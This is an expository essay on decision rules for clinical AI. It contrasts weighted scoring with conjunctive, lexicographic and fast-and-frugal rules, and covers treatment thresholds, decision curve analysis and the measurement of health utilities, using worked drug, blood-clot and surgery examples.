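# Non-compensatory and lexicographic decision rules in clinical AI

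## What makes a decision rule non-compensatory?

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on information about them. Psychologists and economists divide these rules into two broad families. Under a compensatory rule, a good value on one criterion can offset a bad value on another, as when long experience makes up for a job candidate's weak degree. Under a non-compensatory rule, some failing on one criterion decides the outcome regardless of the other criteria. In medicine, risk scores that add up points are compensatory, and contraindications (conditions that rule out a treatment for a particular patient) are non-compensatory. Clinical AI needs decision rules too, because a system that estimates risks must still turn its estimates into an action.

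Methotrexate, a common drug for severe psoriasis, can damage the liver, which is reason enough to avoid it in a patient with a history of alcoholism. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, use a version of this case to show how a scoring system can go wrong. The system gives methotrexate a large penalty for liver risk but also credits it for small advantages, such as coming in pill form and needing fewer visits, and these credits can add up to more than the penalty. The fault is in the decision rule, which treats liver damage as one more item in a total, even if the system's prediction is good.

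The dermatologists Sengupta and Panda argue that clinical AI should by default choose actions with non-compensatory rules that use only the order of values, and reserve complex statistical models for estimating the patient's condition. They would use numerical scoring only to break ties, and only for outcomes measured on scales that support arithmetic.

### Rules that add up

The textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty is expected utility. Each action has several possible outcomes, and each outcome has a probability p and a value u (its utility). The rule picks the action with the highest average value:

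EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A drug with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 80 and a 10% chance of one worth 20 has an expected utility of 74. Any drug with an expected utility of 75 or more ranks higher, however bad its worst outcome is.

A weighted sum does across criteria what expected utility does across outcomes. It multiplies an option's value x on each criterion by a weight w for how much the criterion counts, and adds up the results:

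S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

A score-first pipeline is any design that gives each action a single number of this kind and recommends the action with the highest.

### Rules that eliminate or rank

A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it meets every minimum, that is, x₁ ≥ t₁, x₂ ≥ t₂, and so on, where each t is a cutoff. For example, a day-surgery patient may go home only if pain, blood pressure and oxygen level are all acceptable. A disjunctive rule accepts an option if at least one criterion reaches its cutoff. For example, a patient with back pain gets an urgent scan for any one danger sign, such as loss of bladder control, however reassuring the rest of the examination is. Each kind of rule can be restated as the other, since "scan if there is any danger sign" and "send home only if there is none" describe the same policy.

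A lexicographic rule compares options with each other instead of with a cutoff. It compares them on the most important criterion first and uses the next criterion only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Formally, the rule prefers x to y if xₖ > yₖ on some criterion k and xⱼ = yⱼ on every criterion j that ranks above k. If a patient cares more about avoiding a stroke than about avoiding daily pills, the rule picks the drug with the lowest stroke risk. The number of pills matters only between drugs with equal stroke risk.

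Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a rule in which the order itself is partly a matter of chance. At each stage the chooser picks one aspect, more important aspects being likelier picks, and drops every option that lacks it. This continues until one option is left. With two options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks can make a difference, and *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of Indiana University course notes, gives the resulting formula:

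Pr(A over B) = v(A only) / [v(A only) + v(B only)]

Here v is the total importance of the aspects in question. Suppose one antibiotic covers a resistant strain (importance 3), the other comes as a tablet (importance 1), and they are otherwise alike. The probability of choosing the first is 3/4. This is a plausible theory of how people choose, but a hospital would presumably want to fix the order of the aspects in advance.

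*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher on some quantity. If the person recognises only one of the two, and recognition helps predict the answer, the rule picks that one. Otherwise it looks up the most valid cue, the one that most often points to the right answer. If one option has a positive value on that cue and the other does not, the search stops and the rule picks the positive one. If the cue does not separate them, the rule moves to the next, and it guesses if the cues run out. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's examples of such choices include whom to treat first in an emergency room, an 80-year-old with a heart attack or a 16-year-old from a car accident. The rule is lexicographic in form, but it orders cues by how well they predict, while a patient's priority order reflects what the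 patient cares about. Data on predictive accuracy cannot supply that order.

A fast-and-frugal tree sorts each case into one of two categories. Each level has one question, and at least one answer to it leads directly to a decision. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, describe a tree for patients who may be having a heart attack. If the electrocardiogram shows a raised ST segment (a sign of damage to the heart muscle), the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the next question is whether the patient has chest pain. A patient without chest pain goes to a regular bed. A patient with it goes to coronary care only if at least one of four other typical symptoms is present.

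### Three drugs, three answers

These rules can give different answers from the same facts. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, imagine three people with scores for heart, lungs and liver. The person with the best average has a heart that scores 1 out of 10, so it seems odd to call that person the healthiest. The same numbers can serve as scores for three invented drugs, with higher scores better on every measure.

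| | Liver safety | Effectiveness | Ease of use | Average | All at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 10 | 1 | 6.3 | No |
| Drug B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | No |
| Drug C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | Yes |

A weighted sum with equal weights picks drug B, which is dangerous for the liver. A conjunctive rule that requires a score of at least 5 on every criterion picks drug C. A lexicographic rule that puts liver safety first picks drug A, and ease of use, on which drug A scores 1, does not affect the choice. If that score reflects weekly infusions at a clinic the patient cannot reach, the lexicographic rule has also made a bad choice, because the drug is useless to that patient. A non-compensatory rule can therefore still pick an option that does badly on a criterion the rule was not designed to protect.

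Better tuning could partly remove the disagreement. The weighted sum switches from B to A once liver safety counts more than 9/7 as much as ease of use, which is a modest change. It picks C only if effectiveness counts less than 1/45 as much as liver safety and the weight of ease of use falls in a narrow band a little above three quarters of that of liver safety. Nobody would choose such weights for a drug. The lexicographic rule cannot pick C under any priority order, because C is not the best on any criterion.

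### Ordinal, non-compensatory and sequential

Writers on these rules often confuse three properties. A rule is ordinal if it uses only the order of values on each criterion. It is non-compensatory if there is some failing that strengths on other criteria cannot offset. It is sequential if it uses one criterion at a time and can stop before using them all. A lexicographic rule has all three, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

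The table gives a quick test for the first. If the ease-of-use scores 1, 5 and 10 are relabeled 1, 2 and 3, their order stays the same, so the lexicographic rule still picks A. The equal-weight sum switches from B to A because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Kohli and Jedidi (2007) point out in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* that people can follow a lexicographic rule without being able to say how much better one level is than another.

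A rule can be ordinal and still allow offsetting. Under majority voting among criteria, for example, drug B beats drug C because it does better on two criteria out of three, even though it does worse on the liver. Some theorists use "non-compensatory" more broadly. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, applies the term to preferences that depend only on which criteria favour each option, which includes majority voting. A rule can also prevent offsetting without being ordinal. A cap on the average radiation dose to a kidney does this, since calculating an average requires more than the order of the doses.

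Whether a rule allows early stopping is also separate from whether it is compensatory. Sleboda and Sokolowska note that a conjunctive rule uses all the relevant information about an option, so it is non-compensatory but not frugal. A compensatory rule, on the other hand, can allow early stopping. For example, a checklist might give three points for each of three findings and require six points for admission. A nurse who has found the first two can stop. This sequential rule is still compensatory because any two findings are enough, so one can make up for the absence of another.

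This is a problem for one of Sengupta and Panda's definitions. They call a rule non-compensatory if, once it has stopped, changes in the cues it has not inspected cannot change the action. The nurse's checklist meets this definition, but so does any procedure that stops early, since no action can depend on information that nobody has looked at. Under their second definition, excellence elsewhere cannot offset failure on a critical constraint, and this is the property that rules out methotrexate for the patient with alcoholism.

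Stopping early can reverse a patient's classification. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *FFTrees* with an invented 65-year-old woman assessed for heart disease. Her heart scan is normal and her chest pain is atypical, so a small decision tree classifies her as low-risk after two questions. It never reaches the third question, about an X-ray test of the major vessels, where her result would have counted as a warning. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues, puts her probability of disease at 70.7% and classifies her as high-risk. This single example does not show which method is better.

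### Scores that behave like priorities

With yes/no criteria, a weighted sum can give the same ranking as a lexicographic rule. Suppose three criteria have weights 4, 2 and 1, and each is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The eight possible combinations have totals from 0 to 7, and ranking them by total gives exactly the lexicographic order. Each total is the combination read as a binary number, so 100 (four) ranks above 011 (three). This works because each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones, so meeting every lower criterion can't make up for failing a higher one.

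Adding a threshold to the same three weights, 4, 2 and 1, produces several of the rules above. If the system acts only at a total of 7, every criterion must hold and the rule is conjunctive. If it acts at 1 or more, any criterion suffices and the rule is disjunctive. If it acts at 3 or more, and a raised ST segment is worth 4, chest pain 2 and the other symptoms 1, the rule is the chest-pain tree. A raised ST segment is enough by itself, and without one, both of the other criteria must hold. This is an instance of a theorem Martignon and colleagues report, that a fast-and-frugal tree on yes/no cues amounts to ranking all possible patients lexicographically and cutting the list at one point.

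According to Kohli and Jedidi, a weighted sum of criteria with more than two levels reproduces a lexicographic order if and only if the smallest possible step on each criterion changes the sum by more than the largest possible swings on all later criteria combined. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, as in the drug table, the weights 121, 11 and 1 meet this condition. They give drug A 1,079 points, C 665 and B 241, which is the lexicographic ranking. Ten such criteria would need a top weight of about 2.4 billion. If two or more criteria vary continuously, there is no smallest step, and no set of weights works. No numerical score of any form can represent the order in that case, a result that Kohli and Jedidi trace to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954.

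A clinical system that uses a weighted sum may still be non-compensatory, as Phillips and colleagues concede in a footnote on regression models with very unequal weights. Whether it is depends on the weights, the range of each input and the threshold.

In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, a paper about AI systems that carry out actions such as suspending an account, Lavi (2026) argues that no choice of weights in a scoring system can guarantee that a required condition holds. The system multiplies signals between 0 and 1 by non-negative weights, adds them up and allows the action if the total reaches a threshold. Lavi considers an action that fails one required condition while the other signals are high enough to reach the threshold by themselves. The scoring system allows this action but a conjunctive rule blocks it, so the two are not equivalent.

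But the definition doesn't require that the other signals be able to reach the threshold by themselves. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 7, an action that fails even the least important condition gets at most 6 and doesn't pass. In general, a yes/no condition is strictly required whenever its weight is larger than the gap between the sum of all weights and the threshold. Suppose a drug gets 10 points for having no contraindication, 3 for effectiveness and 2 for ease of use, and needs 12 to pass. The gap is 3, so a contraindicated drug can never pass, but effectiveness and ease of use can still compensate for each other. Lavi exempts scores that someone has turned into explicit hard-constraint systems. But if that exemption covers every set of weights that happens to make a condition strictly required, the claim is true more or less by definition.

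Lavi's argument is stronger for graded signals. Suppose a conjunctive rule requires an action to score at least 0.5 on each of two conditions. It rejects an action that scores 0.4 and 1, and one that scores 1 and 0.4. Any weighted sum with a threshold that rejects both must also reject an action that scores 0.7 and 0.7, because that point is halfway between them, even though it meets both minimums. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore reproduce the rule. A weighted sum can still enforce both minimums, but only by rejecting some actions that meet them.

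The account-suspension example in the same paper shows a more ordinary problem, which is that no weighting can protect a condition the score leaves out. The score has four inputs (automated flags, similarity to known abuse, model confidence and past history), and none of them records whether anyone has verified the context, which is the condition that fails. Even when a score includes every condition, a later change can remove the guarantee that failing any one of them blocks the action. If someone adds a fourth signal worth 2 points to the 4, 2, 1 score and leaves the threshold at 7, an action that fails the least important condition can reach 8 and go through. A separate check on that condition would still block it.

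## What does a system that acts on the highest score assume?

A score-first pipeline estimates a probability from a patient's data, assigns a value to each possible outcome, and recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those values weighted by probability. Consider a patient with a swollen leg who may have deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot that can break off and travel to the lungs. A model uses the patient's age, history and blood test to estimate a 15% probability of a clot. The system then needs a value for each of four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have a clot and may or may not get anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clotting but can cause bleeding). It calculates the expected utility of treating and of not treating, and recommends whichever is higher.

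Sengupta and Panda complain that developers still too often build and evaluate clinical AI as a predictor, which provides only the 15%. The recommendation depends just as much on the four values and on the decision to compare only those two actions.

### The decision threshold

With two actions, the whole calculation comes down to one cutoff on the probability of disease. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived it in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the steps. Let p be the probability of disease. U₁ and U₂ are the values of treating a patient who has the disease and one who does not, and U₃ and U₄ are the values of leaving those same two patients untreated. Treating has the higher expected utility when

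pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ > pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

Collecting terms gives

p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂)

The first bracket is the benefit B of treating a sick patient, and the second is the harm H of treating a healthy one. Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

If H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the patient with a 15% probability of a clot should get the drug.

The same threshold follows from H = 10 and B = 90, because only the ratio matters. A doctor therefore only needs to judge that leaving a clot untreated is nine times as bad as giving the drug needlessly, not place every health outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how a doctor might arrive at such a ratio. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold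 of 10%, and so considers missing the cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

A ratio still requires more information than a ranking. Ranking the four outcomes from best to worst establishes that B and H are positive, but that is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1. Whether judgements about health can support even a ratio is disputed.

The formula needs to change when the model predicts the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the event would otherwise count twice, once in the probability and once in the values. Their corrected threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction (the share of events that treatment prevents). In an example from Vickers and colleagues that fits this formula, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in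 1% of patients, so it is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

### When a better estimate changes nothing

A new risk estimate changes the patient's treatment only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and a new model raises a patient's estimated risk from 30% to 45%, the patient gets the same drug as before, even if 45% is exactly right.

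In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five types of model on the same six predictors in the same 6,087 patients with suspected DVT. For one patient, the estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the 2% cutoff, so the disagreement did not affect the decision. For another, the estimates were 0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.8% and 10%. This range was much narrower, but three estimates were below the cutoff and two were above it, so whether the patient counted as a possible case depended on the choice of model.

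The same reasoning applies to how precise a model has to be. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) gives the example of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), which doctors typically consider at a 10-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. An uncertainty interval from 30% to 95% might be acceptable, because every value in it supports the same prescription. An interval from 5% to 30% might not be acceptable, because it includes values on both sides of the 10% threshold.

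The usual measure of a risk model's quality, the area under the curve (AUC), does not measure any of this. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing every prediction by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would then hear that his risk is 4% and decline a biopsy.

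Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, evaluates a model by the decisions it leads to. It calculates the net benefit at a given threshold p*:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p*/(1 − p*)

The first term is the number of sick patients the model catches, and the second is the number of false alarms, converted into the same unit by the odds at the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, in men of whom 10% have the disease. Among 1,000 such men, the test finds 40 of the 100 cancers and sends 90 of the other 900 men for a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the 90 false alarms cancel out 10 of the 40 cancers, leaving a net benefit of 30 per 1,000, or 0.03.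 Doing a biopsy on everyone finds all 100 cancers but leads to 900 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is zero.

At a threshold of 5% the ranking reverses, with a net benefit of about 35 per 1,000 for the test and 53 for a biopsy on everyone. The two strategies have equal net benefit at a threshold of about 7%. The ranking reverses because a lower threshold places more value on finding a cancer relative to avoiding a biopsy, while the test's accuracy stays the same.

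The DVT study shows that the AUC can provide little information about decisions. Three of the five models had an AUC of 0.84. The last column of this table gives the net benefit calculated from their published sensitivity and specificity at the 2% cutoff.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% | 173 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 172 |
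| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% | 150 |
| No model, everyone counts as a possible case | – | 100% | 0% | 172 |

Ridge regression, a variant of logistic regression that shrinks the weights, put every patient above 2%, so using it is the same as having no model. The neural network was worse than no model at this threshold, because it missed 18% of the clots and a missed clot counts 49 times as much as a false alarm.

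### The assumptions Sengupta and Panda name

Sengupta and Panda list three assumptions behind the score-first pipeline: that a precise probability model can represent the patient's situation, that a stable cardinal scale can represent the value of outcomes, and that choosing the action with the highest expected utility is warranted.

A system that acts on the highest score assumes that its scores are accurate, and there are several reasons to doubt this. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat a missing result as reassuring. It will then go wrong when a hospital starts ordering the test for everyone. The labels that models learn from are often billing codes or discharge diagnoses, which are imperfect stand-ins for disease. Treatments, populations and coding habits also change over time, so a model that was accurate when it was built may not stay accurate.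 Even careful examiners can disagree about what they find on physical examination. One of the six predictors in the DVT study also depends on the examiner's judgment, because it records whether another diagnosis is at least as likely.

Limited data add to the problem. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 models, each built on a different sample of 100 patients from the same population. One person with a true risk of about 50% got estimates ranging from 14% to 85%. With samples of 5,000, estimates for a person at that risk still varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The DVT study probably understates how much models would disagree in practice, because Yusufujiang and colleagues gave all five models the same filled-in values for missing data.

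But expected utility can handle an uncertain probability if someone can say how likely each value is. Suppose a patient's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The expected utility of treating is the same as if the risk were known to be 15%, because the formula is linear in the probability, so the system can use the average and ignore the spread. When a model moves to a new hospital, there may be no basis for saying how likely each value is. Sengupta and Panda would then represent the patient's risk as a set of possible probabilities without weights. But if the set runs from 5% to 25% and the treatment threshold is 10%, the set doesn't determine whether to treat the patient, and someone still has to decide.

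The second assumption, about values, raises problems of measurement that better data on patients' illnesses would not solve.

On the third, Vickers and colleagues defend choosing the highest-scoring option even when its lead is small. In their example, a person hurrying home has recorded journey times on two bus routes, which average 30 and 35 minutes. The 30-minute route is the better choice even if the difference is not statistically significant. Sengupta and Panda would have a clinical system return both actions when the evidence doesn't show which is better. The bus example is convincing for someone who has to choose now. But a clinician can often order another test or ask the patient what matters most, and the size of the lead then helps show whether finding out more is worthwhile. Vickers and colleagues accept something close to this when they say confidence intervals can help decide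 whether more research is needed.

### Risk, options and patients

The pipeline also makes the less obvious assumption that the patients at highest risk gain most from treatment. This is true if treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, but it can be wrong if the proportion varies. For example, a patient whose 12% risk falls by a fifth gains 2.4 percentage points, while one whose 8% risk falls by half gains 4.

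Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, therefore proposes selecting patients by their predicted benefit. A modelling study of Chinese adults, *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* (2025), compared this criterion with selection by absolute risk. Among people aged 40 to 60, those selected only by the benefit criterion had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L and systolic blood pressure of 145, compared with 2.4 and 165 for those selected only by the risk criterion. The researchers conclude that the benefit criterion is better at finding people whose risk comes from high cholesterol. Because the benefits are model predictions, the study shows that the two criteria select different people, but not how much better those people would do.

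Even good evidence that benefit rises with risk doesn't show that a decision rule helps. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel, 2019) discusses Oncotype DX, a 21-gene score for the risk that breast cancer will return elsewhere in the body. Researchers reanalysed an earlier trial and found that the effect of chemotherapy differed with the score. A later trial found that patients with mid-range scores did no worse on hormone therapy alone than on both treatments. But according to Sachs and colleagues, as of 2019 no trial had directly compared using the score with the previous practice of giving everyone both.

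The system also assumes that its list of actions is complete and that every action on it is feasible. Sachs and colleagues argue that developers must specify the possible actions before they can build or test a decision rule. In their example, early treatment of Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel), the only two actions are giving one drug or giving a combination. A list can also include actions that aren't feasible, as in Sengupta and Panda's psoriasis case, where the patient cannot afford the drug with the highest score.

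Adding an action can change the advice for patients whose risk has stayed the same. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a diagnostic test to the choice between treating and not treating, which replaced the single cutoff with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, treats without testing above the upper one, and follows the test result in between. With the earlier values of H = 1 and B = 9, and a harmless, free test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the cutoffs are about 1.2% and 50%. The patient with a 15% probability of a clot, whom the two-action system would treat at once, should therefore have the test first. The expected gain over doing nothing is 1.13 with the test and 0.5 with immediate treatment. A system without the test on its list would recommend the worse option even if its probability and values were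 correct.

The pipeline also usually applies one set of weights to all patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the treatment threshold by a factor for how bad a patient considers the harms of treatment compared with the event it prevents. If the threshold is 10% for a patient who considers the two equally bad, it is 20% for one who considers the harms twice as bad. At a 15% risk of the event, the first patient should have the treatment and the second should not.

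Vickers and colleagues give a partial answer. If a model has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable patient might hold, it is worth using whatever an individual's threshold is. The prostate test fails this condition if reasonable thresholds go below 7%. A man with young children who is very worried about cancer might have a threshold of 5%, and he would do better to go straight to biopsy. Even when a model meets the condition, turning a risk into advice requires the individual patient's threshold.

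### How often noise reverses a choice

Suppose one action is truly better than another by a gap Δ in expected utility. The system's estimate of the gap contains a random error, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The system picks the worse action whenever the error is below −Δ. As Sengupta and Panda show, the probability of this is

Pr(reversal) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.02 and a gap of 0.01, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. With a gap of 0.06 it is Φ(−3), or about 1 in 740.

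Sengupta and Panda take this as an argument against relying on scores, because medicine is full of near-ties, such as whether to admit a patient or send them home. But near-ties are also where picking the wrong action costs least on average. The expected loss is the gap times the probability of a reversal:

Expected loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ/σ)

The average loss from reversals is 0.0031 for the gap of 0.01 and 0.00008 for the gap of 0.06. The loss is largest when the gap is about three quarters of σ. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021), which studies how to choose a policy using evidence from other populations, reports that the maximum is about 0.17σ. With σ = 0.02, the average loss is therefore at most 0.0034, whatever the true gap.

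Sengupta and Panda add that large clinical errors are often more common than a normal distribution implies. This raises the maximum expected loss, but not above σ/2 for any symmetric error with standard deviation σ. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a reversal to σ²/(2Δ²), and symmetry limits it to one half. Multiplying the smaller limit by Δ gives an expected loss of at most σ/2.

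Making reversals as rare as possible can do harm. In *How Much to Experiment?*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) consider a trial that gives each of two treatments to half its participants, after which the rest of the population gets the one that did better. A larger trial is less likely to pick the wrong treatment, but it also gives the worse treatment to more people while it runs. Under a normal approximation, they prove that enrolling more than a third of the population always leads to a larger expected loss than enrolling a third. In simulations based on a job-training experiment, larger trials led to the wrong choice less often but had a higher total loss.

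The ceiling of 0.17σ is low only if σ is small, and even small losses add up across many patients. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* examines a model that predicts death after a heart attack. At a threshold of 2%, using the model has a net benefit 0.0020 higher than treating everyone. Uncertainty about which strategy is better reduces net benefit by 0.0005 on average. Across all heart attacks in the United States in a year, that loss is equivalent to 400 fewer true positives or 19,600 more false positives.

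### When the loss is not small

The argument about near-ties assumes that errors are as likely to favour one action as the other. Missing data, faulty labels and changes in practice often push estimates in one direction. Suppose the true gap is 0.05 and the system's error has the same σ of 0.02, but also a bias of 0.06 against the better action. The system then picks the worse action 69% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.035, ten times the earlier ceiling. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that the largest possible expected loss grows without limit as the bias grows. In this example, more data of the same kind would reduce σ but not the bias, so the system would pick the worse action almost every time.

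Wrong values can do the same damage even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a system assumes that B is nine times H, but a particular patient considers the two equally bad, so that B = H = 1. Her treatment threshold is 50%. If the system correctly estimates her risk at 30%, it recommends treatment and calculates a gain of 2.0. By her own values, treatment has an expected loss of 0.4. Testing how the recommendation responds to small errors would not reveal the problem, because the system's scores for treating and not treating are far apart.

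So I would put less weight on the frequency of reversals than Sengupta and Panda do, and more on bias and on whose values the system uses.

Frequent reversals are a weak objection to scoring if errors are unbiased and the values are right, and counting reversals misses the worst failures if either condition doesn't hold.

### Cutoffs and stability

Non-compensatory rules can also reverse a decision after a small change in an estimate. A rule that bars a drug when the estimated risk of liver damage is above 5% allows it at 4.9% and bars it at 5.1%. The same formula applies, with the distance to the cutoff in place of Δ. If the true risk is 4% and the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the rule will bar the drug 31% of the time because of noise.

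Such a reversal can do more harm than one in a score. If errors are unbiased, a score's ranking is likely to reverse only when it rates two actions as nearly equal, but a cutoff can remove an action that is far better than the rest. If the barred drug is better than the next option by 0.2, the average loss is 0.06, about 18 times the ceiling of 0.0034. A defender of the cutoff could fairly reply that this calculation uses the score's values, which may give too little weight to liver damage. But that reply defends the cutoff because it reflects the right values, not because it is more stable.

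A small change in scores can still change the result when a rule includes a tolerance, but at a different point. If the rule treats differences of up to 0.02 as ties, an increase in the difference from 0.019 to 0.021 breaks the tie. A tolerance helps mainly if the system offers both actions when they tie.

Sengupta and Panda propose measuring stability as the probability that a small, plausible change in the input changes the recommended action. Riley and Collins use a related measure, the classification instability index, for which they rebuild a model many times from resampled data and count how often a patient moves to the other side of the cutoff. They expect the index to be high for patients close to the cutoff, and they note that a model can benefit a population even if its predictions for individuals are unstable.

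A system that always gives the same advice is useless, even though it is perfectly stable by either measure. The ridge regression model in the DVT study, for example, put all 6,087 patients above the 2% cutoff, so swapping one patient's data for another's would never change the result. Sengupta and Panda avoid this problem by also evaluating systems on net benefit, which would show that the model adds nothing. A single measure could instead weight each reversal by how much it harms the patient, but calculating that harm requires the kind of numerical utilities that they want to use sparingly.

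## When is a numerical utility scale for health outcomes unwarranted?

A patient who walks with a cane is offered an operation that has a 60% chance of letting her walk unaided and a 40% chance of leaving her in need of a wheelchair. She ranks walking unaided first, the cane second and the wheelchair last. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the operation has an expected utility of 0.6. She should have the operation if the cane is worth 0.5, but not if it is worth 0.8. Both values are consistent with her ranking, so the ranking alone cannot determine whether she should have the operation.

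Sengupta and Panda conclude from such cases that clinical systems should treat values as ordinal by default. Patients can usually say what they care about most, but they can seldom give stable numbers at the bedside, and many work out their preferences only while being asked about them. Whether that default is right depends on whether anyone can measure how much she values the cane.

### Scale types and their arithmetic

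Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four kinds by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. A length of 10 inches is also 25.4 centimetres, so a conclusion that holds in only one of these units is not about length.

| Scale | Example | Permitted change | Statistics that survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood group | Any relabelling that keeps groups distinct | Counts, most common value |
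| Ordinal | Mild, moderate or severe pain | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Survival in months | Multiply by a positive number | All of these, and ratios |

Expected utility is a weighted mean, so it needs at least an interval scale. Economists call a utility on such a scale cardinal. The treatment threshold also needs only an interval scale, because it is calculated from a ratio of differences in value.

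Stevens himself thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averaging them was improper but often fruitful. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the four types to decide which analyses statistical software should offer. That dispute is mostly about describing data, where a researcher can try an average and see whether it predicts anything. In the cane example, the average determines the treatment, and no later data on the patient's walking would show whether 0.5 or 0.8 was correct.

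### How gambles turn a ranking into a scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get an interval scale from nothing but choices between gambles. The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. In terms of treatments they are:

- Completeness: for any two options, the patient prefers one or is indifferent.
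- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place.

An interviewer finds the utility of keeping the cane by offering the patient operations with different chances of success. Continuity guarantees that at some chance she will be indifferent between having the operation and keeping the cane. If that chance is 80%, keeping the cane has a utility of 0.8.

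The independence axiom makes this number useful for other decisions. Suppose physiotherapy would give her an even chance of walking unaided or staying on the cane. The cane is as good to her as an 80% chance of walking unaided with a 20% chance of the wheelchair, so independence lets her replace the cane with that gamble. Physiotherapy is then as good as a 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% chance of walking unaided, with a 10% chance of the wheelchair. Any treatment reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

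The theorem is not in doubt, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof of it that a computer can check, so only its axioms can be disputed.

A utility scale built from one person's choices between gambles describes only that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that two people can give identical answers to every gamble even if one finds the best outcome a dream come true and the other finds it merely tolerable. Health economists set death at 0 and full health at 1 for everybody. This lets them add values across patients, but it assumes that the difference between death and full health matters equally to each patient, which no set of gambles can show.

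### The axiom that strict priorities break

Suppose a man who walks with a cane puts avoiding death above everything else, and an operation could let him walk unaided. He prefers the cane if the operation carries any risk of death, and the operation if it carries none. No probability of death makes him indifferent between the two, so his preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, though they can still satisfy the other three axioms.

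Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe expected utility theory without the continuity axiom. Each gamble has a list of expected utilities instead of one, and the chooser compares the lists lexicographically. In their example, an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with equal probabilities of ruin, maximises expected wealth. A patient might likewise first minimise the risk of death and then maximise expected quality of life.

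Giving up continuity therefore does not remove the need for cardinal values. Quality of life, in second place, still needs an interval scale if it has three or more levels, while the risk of death can be compared by probability alone because there are only two outcomes. A priority list needs no numerical values if every item on it is a yes/no event, as in death, then stroke, then a hospital stay.

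### How researchers measure health utilities

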